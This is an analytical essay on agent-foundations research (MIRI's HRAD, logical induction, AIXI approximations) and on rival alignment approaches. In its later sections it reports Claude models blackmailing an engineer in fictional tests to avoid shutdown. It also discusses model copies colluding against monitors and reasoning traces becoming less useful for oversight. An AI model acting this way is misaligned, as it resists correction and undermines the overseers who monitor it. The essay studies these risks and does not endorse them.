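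A more modest use of the theory might avoid the difficulty. A commenter on Dewey's assessment compared HRAD to temporal logic, which programmers use when several processes share the same data. Programmers can use it to state a precise requirement, such as that a process waiting for a resource will eventually get it, and then check a design against that requirement. The logic doesn't cover the program's speed or user interface. HRAD might similarly yield precise requirements for part of an AI system. Dewey suggested testing whether HRAD could help with existing systems by trying to use it to understand how a program such as AlphaGo might fail, since AlphaGo faces logical uncertainty about how a game will turn out.

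### The review of five papers

Dewey's next reason was that HRAD had won over few AI researchers. Much of his evidence came from a review Open Philanthropy organized in 2016. MIRI submitted five recent results it considered especially noteworthy, four on logical uncertainty and one on systems that reason about themselves. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favor work by newer staff. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) took part, along with seven computer science professors and a graduate student from outside.

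The reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but mostly unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on making a theorem-proving program reason about its own proof system. The paper's outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work, but noted that the paper never tried the method on a self-updating program, the use that motivated it. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years.

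MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress. Soares agreed that two of the papers weren't compelling on their own. One gave a way to respect logical relations between sentences, and the other a way to learn statistical patterns in sentences' truth values. He found it interesting that the simple methods for these two tasks were incompatible, because trying to combine them led to logical induction. That result was the fifth submission, but MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted it kept confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, not the outside reviewers.

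The review therefore tells us little about MIRI's best result. Later in 2017, a machine learning researcher whom the field regards as outstanding gave logical induction a very positive review. This praise was a main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). Given the balance of its advisers' opinions, Open Philanthropy was still skeptical that MIRI's research was valuable, though more confident that it had some chance of being extremely valuable.

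Dewey considered whether MIRI's unusual style and its distance from universities could explain the lack of interest in HRAD. He thought something similar had happened in philosophy, where MIRI's work on decision theory was a real advance but had few advocates. He doubted this explanation for HRAD because the reviewers mostly described the papers accurately, and because AI researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as corrigibility. A commenter pointed out that all four advisers either had a background in machine learning or favored an approach based on it. Another replied that Christiano knew MIRI's work as well as anyone outside the institute and had started out pursuing its approach. These expert opinions are indirect evidence about the theory's value, and they came from a small group with much in common.

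### Christiano's crater

The drop from 20% to 10% came mostly from an alternative that Dewey called learning to reason from humans. Researchers would train a system to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval, so a very harmful decision could come only from a series of steps that people had endorsed. The system would also learn to recognize unfamiliar situations and check with people before acting. Dewey thought there was about a 75% chance that other research, especially this approach, was more promising than HRAD. Learning to reason from humans suited existing machine learning and didn't require researchers to find and formally solve every important problem of reasoning in advance.

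He borrowed Christiano's argument that such a system wouldn't have to copy human judgment perfectly. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they wouldn't approve of an AI killing its user. In Christiano's view, many interpretations of human preferences are close enough to the right one to be good enough. A system that starts with any of them will ask its user what to do and won't manipulate them, and this behavior eventually leads it to the right interpretation.

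If Christiano is right, designers don't need an exact theory of what people want. But his argument assumes that the system acts on its interpretation of human preferences. Soares worried that gradient descent could produce a system that understands those preferences but pursues something else. Christiano allows for this sort of failure when he says that a bad outcome is more likely to come from messing up the underlying framework.

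In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai suggested that Christiano's approach might look better than MIRI's only because fewer people had looked for its faults. One possible fault was that a human overseer might forbid a powerful but dangerous technique, leaving the system to compete with others that use it. Christiano replied that his plan was concrete enough to criticize, since he was already writing code for it, and that MIRI would eventually meet many of the same problems. He said that Solomonoff induction and logical inductors have reliability problems much like those of machine learning, and he thought this was a reason to work on the shared problems before decision theory or logical uncertainty. Dai concluded instead that theorists should look for a better ideal than Solomonoff induction.

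Dewey also expected that if a lack of theory was dangerous, some of the resulting failures would show up in early, weaker systems, and researchers could respond then. He accepted that other failures might not show up early, for example if a system behaved well only until it was powerful enough to misbehave. Soares was less optimistic about fixing problems late. He thinks AI designers can make many mistakes that seem small at the time but leave a system extremely hard to align, similar to a choice the designers of the C programming language made in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a null character instead of storing the text's length at the start. If the marker is missing, a program can run on into whatever lies next in memory, and this choice was still a major source of security flaws decades later.

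He expected that serious flaws would usually leave developers with a system that didn't work, or one they could see was misaligned but couldn't fix in a reasonable time, rather than end in catastrophe. The C example supports him, because programmers have known about the problem for decades and still live with it. It is weaker support for HRAD, because nobody needed a new theory of computation to think of storing the length.

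### Theory without experiments

In August 2025 the argument moved on to how a theory of agents could be tested. Alex Altair, who wrote *Agent foundations*, says he spends his time reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and that he struggles even to imagine a relevant experiment. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist, and building one would be too dangerous. He thinks existing AI models don't display that kind of agency. In his view, researchers already have enough information about agents and need to understand it better.

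An anonymous commenter replied that experiments are how researchers find out whether a mathematical model describes anything real. For every model that captures a complex system, vastly more look similar but fail to capture it, and a theorem can be valid in any of them. People remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. The commenter added that researchers do have agents to study, namely humans and AI models that anyone can query cheaply. If a theory of agency can't explain anything about either, there is little reason to trust it about the first powerful AI, which may be just as messy. Experiments could also show to what extent real AI systems behave like agents.

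Another commenter listed ideas that began with pure thought, including relativity, information theory and Turing machines, and pointed out that most experiments are forgotten too. The first commenter replied that such ideas succeeded because scientists later checked them against observations. These points are compatible, since theory can come first, but no one can tell whether a theory is one of the successes until someone tests it.

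A third critic, Nate Showell, compared agent foundations to string theory, a proposed account of the fundamental particles that predicts distinctive effects at energies far beyond any experiment. He argued that agent foundations can't be tested either, because it studies idealized superintelligence. Altair called this a misconception. He wants to understand agency in general and to have a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years he doesn't have one, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more.

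This answer makes Altair's work testable in principle, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that what he is studying doesn't appear in existing models. If a finished theory will make predictions about those models, they could already help him choose between unfinished theories. The complaint about experiments is therefore a fair criticism of his method as well as his results.

Altair's main precedent is Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936 without experiments and, in Altair's account, did it so that people could build better computers. Two commenters doubted that this was his motive. One recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was trying to answer a question in pure mathematics, David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide which mathematical statements are provable. Altair said he wasn't very confident of his version. Whatever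 Turing's motive, the theory came before the machines. But Turing started with a precise question from Hilbert, and researchers in Altair's field are still choosing their mathematical objects.

Nobody knows yet whether agency can be described as neatly as computation. Mateusz Bagiński, who was sympathetic to Altair's post, suggested that studying agency might be more like studying complex systems, where observation often guides theory. For example, biologists knew that an animal's metabolic rate rises with its size in a regular way (Kleiber's law) before Geoffrey West and his colleagues derived the law from the networks that carry resources around the body.

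When Showell asked for testable predictions, Wyeth replied that he had predicted language models would be reasonably good at predicting data drawn from Solomonoff's distribution without extra training, and that they apparently are. He called the connection very loose, but the example shows that work on idealized models can lead to experiments on neural networks. Dewey had anticipated this kind of result in 2017. He thought someone might describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction and still learn nothing useful about how it works or might fail. To answer him, theorists would have to use the comparison to predict a failure that machine learning researchers had missed.

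## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

The two sides disagree about whether a theory of ideal reasoning can be exact enough to support conclusions about a trained network, whether training on human judgement can work without such a theory, and whether the theory could be ready in time.

### Momentum or fitness

In September 2018, Richard Ngo named one side of the dispute over exactness "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality*, an entry on Issa Rice's wiki, quotes him describing it as the view that "reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness". Physicists define momentum with a short equation, but biologists can't do the same for an organism's fitness, because it depends on the whole organism and its environment. Ngo was skeptical of realism in 2018 but has since come to hold a similar view.

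The wiki entry adds that people disagree even about what they are disagreeing about. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, try to sort this out by separating four arguments for HRAD:

- Incidental utility: the research teaches us something useful for safety. For example, Wei Dai thinks decision theory could reveal how an AI might fail because of a flawed decision procedure.
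- Deconfusion: people can't align an advanced AI while they are still confused about what agents are.
- Precise specification: an exact theory of rationality would let people build at least one AI that they understand from the ground up.
- Prediction: an exact theory would let people take any AI, including an opaque neural network, and predict roughly what it will do.

All of these arguments except incidental utility include the claim that alignment will fail without the research. Incidental utility and deconfusion need only clearer concepts, while precise specification and prediction need a precise theory, which Rice and Manheim define as one that people can build at least two more levels on. Their example is economics, where researchers tried to work up from personal preferences to markets, and from markets to inflation and recessions.

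Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, uses this standard to criticize MIRI. He expects MIRI's theories will always be too imprecise to support two further levels, and he thinks there are too many steps between a loose theory of agents and a working AI for the theory to help. Christiano doubts that an exact theory exists, because he expects the details of good reasoning to be messy. Dewey thought even an exact theory might be too demanding to apply to a practical system.

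Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made the prediction argument, although Dewey and other critics seem to have been answering it. The one clear supporter they found was John Wentworth, who works outside MIRI. He compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics. In principle, statistical mechanics adds nothing to quantum mechanics, but physicists could predict little of interest without it. MIRI's staff mostly argued for deconfusion. That argument would still stand if the critics were right that nobody will ever have an exact theory of arbitrary networks, but it is also the hardest to test.

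A theorist could answer Shah by using a theorem about ideal reasoners to correctly predict something about a trained network that machine learning researchers had missed. Three recent papers try to connect the theory of ideal reasoners to real systems, with varying success.

### A network trained on random computation

Solomonoff's predictor is the best way to predict the output of a randomly chosen program. This suggests training an ordinary network to predict a lot of such output, then testing whether it can predict things it has never seen. An earlier team that included Hutter did this with small networks. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) used larger networks and tested them on real text and computer code.

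Bloem starts with a pool of strings that have almost no structure. Half repeat a single character and half are pure noise. Each string passes through a small neural network with random weights, which turns it into a new string with some patterns. This goes back into the pool, where another random network may process it again and deepen the patterns. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, then learns to predict the next character in about 20 million of these strings, each 512 characters long, without training on any human data.

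Bloem proves that each round of the random step gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability it had in the round before, so repeating the step never loses any patterns. With suitable networks, $n + 2$ rounds also cover everything a universal Turing machine can produce in $n$ steps. However, the fraction guaranteed over all the rounds shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows, so the proof doesn't reach Solomonoff's full distribution.

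The test measures the network's prediction error in bits per character. Random guessing scores 8, and lower is better. Bloem's stronger baseline is a Markov model that predicts each character from at most five preceding ones, using statistics from the same stretch of text the transformer sees. With no further training, the transformer beat random guessing on every dataset. It did substantially better than the Markov model on the real-world data (which included Wikipedia, a German book and JavaScript code), and larger transformers did better still.

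The transformer did worse than the Markov model on most of the artificial datasets. One of these repeats a sequence of six random bits followed by the same six in reverse, with new random bits each time. Half the characters can be predicted from the other half, so a perfect predictor would score 0.5. A short program can do this, so a good approximation of Solomonoff induction should find the pattern easily, but the transformer didn't. Bloem admits that calling the method "universal" is a slight overstatement.

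Bloem also trained one of the transformers further on Wikipedia and on the source code of Linux. It reached about the same final performance as a fresh network with about a million fewer examples, and it kept most of its ability on other kinds of data. That count leaves out the 20 million synthetic strings it was first trained on, which reduce the total amount of training only if the model is reused for many later tasks.

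This is good evidence that the theory of ideal prediction can guide work on neural networks. It doesn't help with alignment, because the experiment measures how well a network predicts and doesn't involve goals. Its most likely practical use is to let developers train capable systems with less human data. Dai cited this kind of risk, speeding up AI capabilities, as a reason he stopped his own research on decision theory.

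### Agents that predict themselves

The paper by Meulemans and colleagues is about agents with goals, which brings it closer to alignment. Its agents avoid AIXI's failure to model itself by predicting their own actions. The paper proves that if the true universe is among their hypotheses, such agents come arbitrarily close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are correlated with those of others.

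The paper traces this correlation to the Solomonoff prior, which favors universes with short descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the description can use the same code twice. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with this prior always starts out believing that its own behavior carries some information about the rest of the world, including other agents, so nobody has to add the assumption that similar agents behave alike.

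They suggest that their agents are a good model for AI systems built on language models, which also learn to predict actions and observations together. If so, copies of the same model might cooperate without communicating. This could help when they negotiate on people's behalf, but it would be a safety problem if one copy were supposed to monitor another. Researchers could test this by checking whether models cooperate more with their own copies than with other equally capable models, and whether any difference persists when nothing in their training data describes the prisoner's dilemma.

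The theorems concern agents with an uncomputable prior, so they don't establish that real models behave this way. They guarantee that the agents will do well as judged by their own beliefs, but that need not be good for anyone else.

### What an approximation keeps

Dewey asked whether an approximation of an ideal agent would keep the properties that made the ideal attractive. Suwandi (2026) answers part of this question with exact bounds in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*. In this setup, a network has learned to approximate an AIXI-style mixture of possible environments, with a small average error on its training data. An agent then uses the network to plan, and the agent's plans determine which situations the network has to predict next. These may differ from the situations it learned from.

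Let $\eta$ be the network's error in training, measured in bits. Let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest program for the true environment $\mu$, and let $\kappa$ measure how much more often the agent enters a situation than the training data did. The extra prediction error can then be as large as a constant times

$$\kappa\,\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$$

The possible error doubles with each additional bit in the environment's description, and it is ten times larger for a course of action that was ten times rarer in training. Suwandi proves that infinitely many computable environments produce errors of this order, so a better proof couldn't rule them out.

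One of Suwandi's examples shows how this can mislead a planner. An agent makes 20 yes-or-no choices in a row. Every sequence of choices has a 50% chance of a reward except 20 noes, which has a 25% chance. The network wrongly predicts 75% for that sequence. If the choices in the training data were random, only about one run in a million contained the sequence, so the error hardly affected the network's training score. But the planner picks the sequence with the highest predicted chance of a reward, so it chooses 20 noes every time.

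Some guarantees still hold. If rewards have a fixed upper limit, the error in a plan's predicted value is at most the chance of entering a poorly covered situation plus a term that grows with the square root of $\eta$. Suwandi applies this bound to Golden Handcuffs, Ebtekar and Cohen's design for a pessimistic agent that hands control to a human mentor when its prospects look bad enough. With a more cautious threshold, an approximate version can make every handover the ideal agent would have made. However, the margin of caution may have to be very large in situations that were rare in training, and there is no guarantee for situations that never came up in training.

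The approximation can be less safe than the ideal agent even if both always agree on when to hand over control to a mentor. Suppose the ideal agent rates two actions equally and takes the first, but a tiny error leads the approximate agent to take the second. Neither agent calls the mentor, but in one of the possible worlds only the second action is disastrous.

Of the three papers, Suwandi's comes closest to helping with alignment, because it concerns a safety mechanism and states the conditions a learned model would have to meet for the mechanism to work. It falls short of the test for Shah's objection in two ways. First, as Suwandi acknowledges, machine learning researchers already knew that a model can predict well on its training data and still mislead a planner, so only the size of the problem is new. Second, nobody has shown that a deployed network meets the conditions, and a low training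 loss isn't enough to show it.

### Does good judgement carry over?

The rival approach is to train a network on examples of good human judgement and rely on it to behave well in situations the examples didn't cover. Christiano argued that even a rough understanding of what people want would be enough to rule out the worst behavior. This was mostly speculation in 2017, but there are now experiments.

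Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found that models put under pressure in fictional scenarios sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to train this out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well only reduced the rate of bad behavior from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its decision in terms of its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data of this kind reduced it to about 1%.

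Another dataset did as well with 3 million tokens (word fragments) as this larger one did with 85 million, although it looked nothing like the test. In the smaller dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, but the AI isn't under any pressure and has no tools to misuse. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that step the rate was 19%.

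Training on examples that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate, broader audits, whereas the model trained on advice did better on both. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

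This supports Christiano, since moral advice to a stranger changed what the model did when its own interests were at stake, and nobody needed a theory of agency. It also supports Demski's warning about relying on tests, because two models can score equally well on the blackmail test and behave differently elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues found the better dataset by trying many variants, and their explanation, that the model learns reasons as well as actions, is a hypothesis they formed along the way.

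Other attempts have had mixed results. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, tried to rid a model of unwanted traits by removing the training examples that seemed to cause them. For some small sets of prompts, the model stopped blackmailing when a different model wrote the answers, but not when the prompts were deleted. They don't know what in the remaining data carries the trait. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an OpenAI experiment in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved behavior more broadly. The effect appeared in one open model but was much weaker in others.

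In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May result that broad generalization is possible with the right data, because Lindsey was describing what usually happens. He also reported that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is becoming a less reliable way to catch misbehavior.

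Lindsey's team has also shifted its main aim, from fully understanding the mechanisms inside neural networks to doing work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Critics of agent foundations often recommend studying real networks as the better way to become less confused. That research has far more data to work with, but it isn't close to a complete theory either.

The views of Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers behind *Teaching Claude Why*, partly support each side. He wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", and that he would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on ideal reflection over what a typical person would. He is nevertheless very worried about future systems. If he is right, the good results so far are real but come from the easier part of the problem.

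To settle whether alignment needs a prior theory of agents, researchers would have to predict before training which behaviors a dataset will change and which it won't, then see whether they are right about systems whose work people can no longer easily check. More good scores on known tests won't be enough. Accurate predictions based on experience alone would weaken the case for a prior theory. If the predictions keep failing as models improve, researchers will need some theory of what training produces, though it may not be one that starts from AIXI or logical induction.

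### MIRI changes course

MIRI itself no longer expects the theory to arrive in time. In 2018, Soares announced new research directions beyond agent foundations, including a search for an alternative to today's machine learning that people could understand from the start. MIRI kept most of this work private. At the end of 2020, Soares reported that the effort had largely failed, because neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

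In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments slowed AI development. Later that year, its agent foundations team stopped being part of MIRI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky call for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

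Critics can fairly take this as agreement with Open Philanthropy's advisers, who said in 2016 that the theory was unlikely to help if deep learning produced powerful AI first. But MIRI hasn't accepted that the critics' methods will work. Soares still thinks that people who train powerful systems without understanding them will probably lose control of them. He has given up on gaining that understanding before the systems are built, so he wants to stop people from building them.

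### AI systems as theorists

MIRI made these decisions when a theory of agents had to come from a handful of people. By late 2026, AI systems were proving major theorems in mathematics. If such systems can do in days what used to take a research group years, a theory that once looked decades away might arrive sooner.

How much this helps depends on whether the theory lacks proofs or definitions. Some problems in the field are already precise. Suwandi's bounds are theorems about defined quantities, and AIXI Labs wants to prove safety results about variants of AIXI. An AI that is good at proofs could speed up this work a great deal. But researchers still don't agree on how to define corrigibility or an agent. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition of corrigibility, but not that an AI fitting the definition would let people correct it.

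Choosing between definitions takes judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, and a model that is good at proofs may still lack it. Developers can train a model on proofs by checking whether each one is valid, but they have no such check for whether a research idea is good.

Help from AI would favor Wyeth's way of working over Garrabrant's. Wyeth asks exact questions about an existing model, which an AI can help to answer. Garrabrant is looking for concepts that nobody has yet written down, and people may still have to do most of that themselves. A new risk is that AI systems could produce correct theorems about agents much faster than anyone can work out whether the theorems matter. Faster proofs alone would not show that the theory can arrive in time. Better evidence would be an AI system proposing a definition of corrigibility that specialists tried hard to break and couldn't, and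 that correctly predicted which trained models would resist correction.
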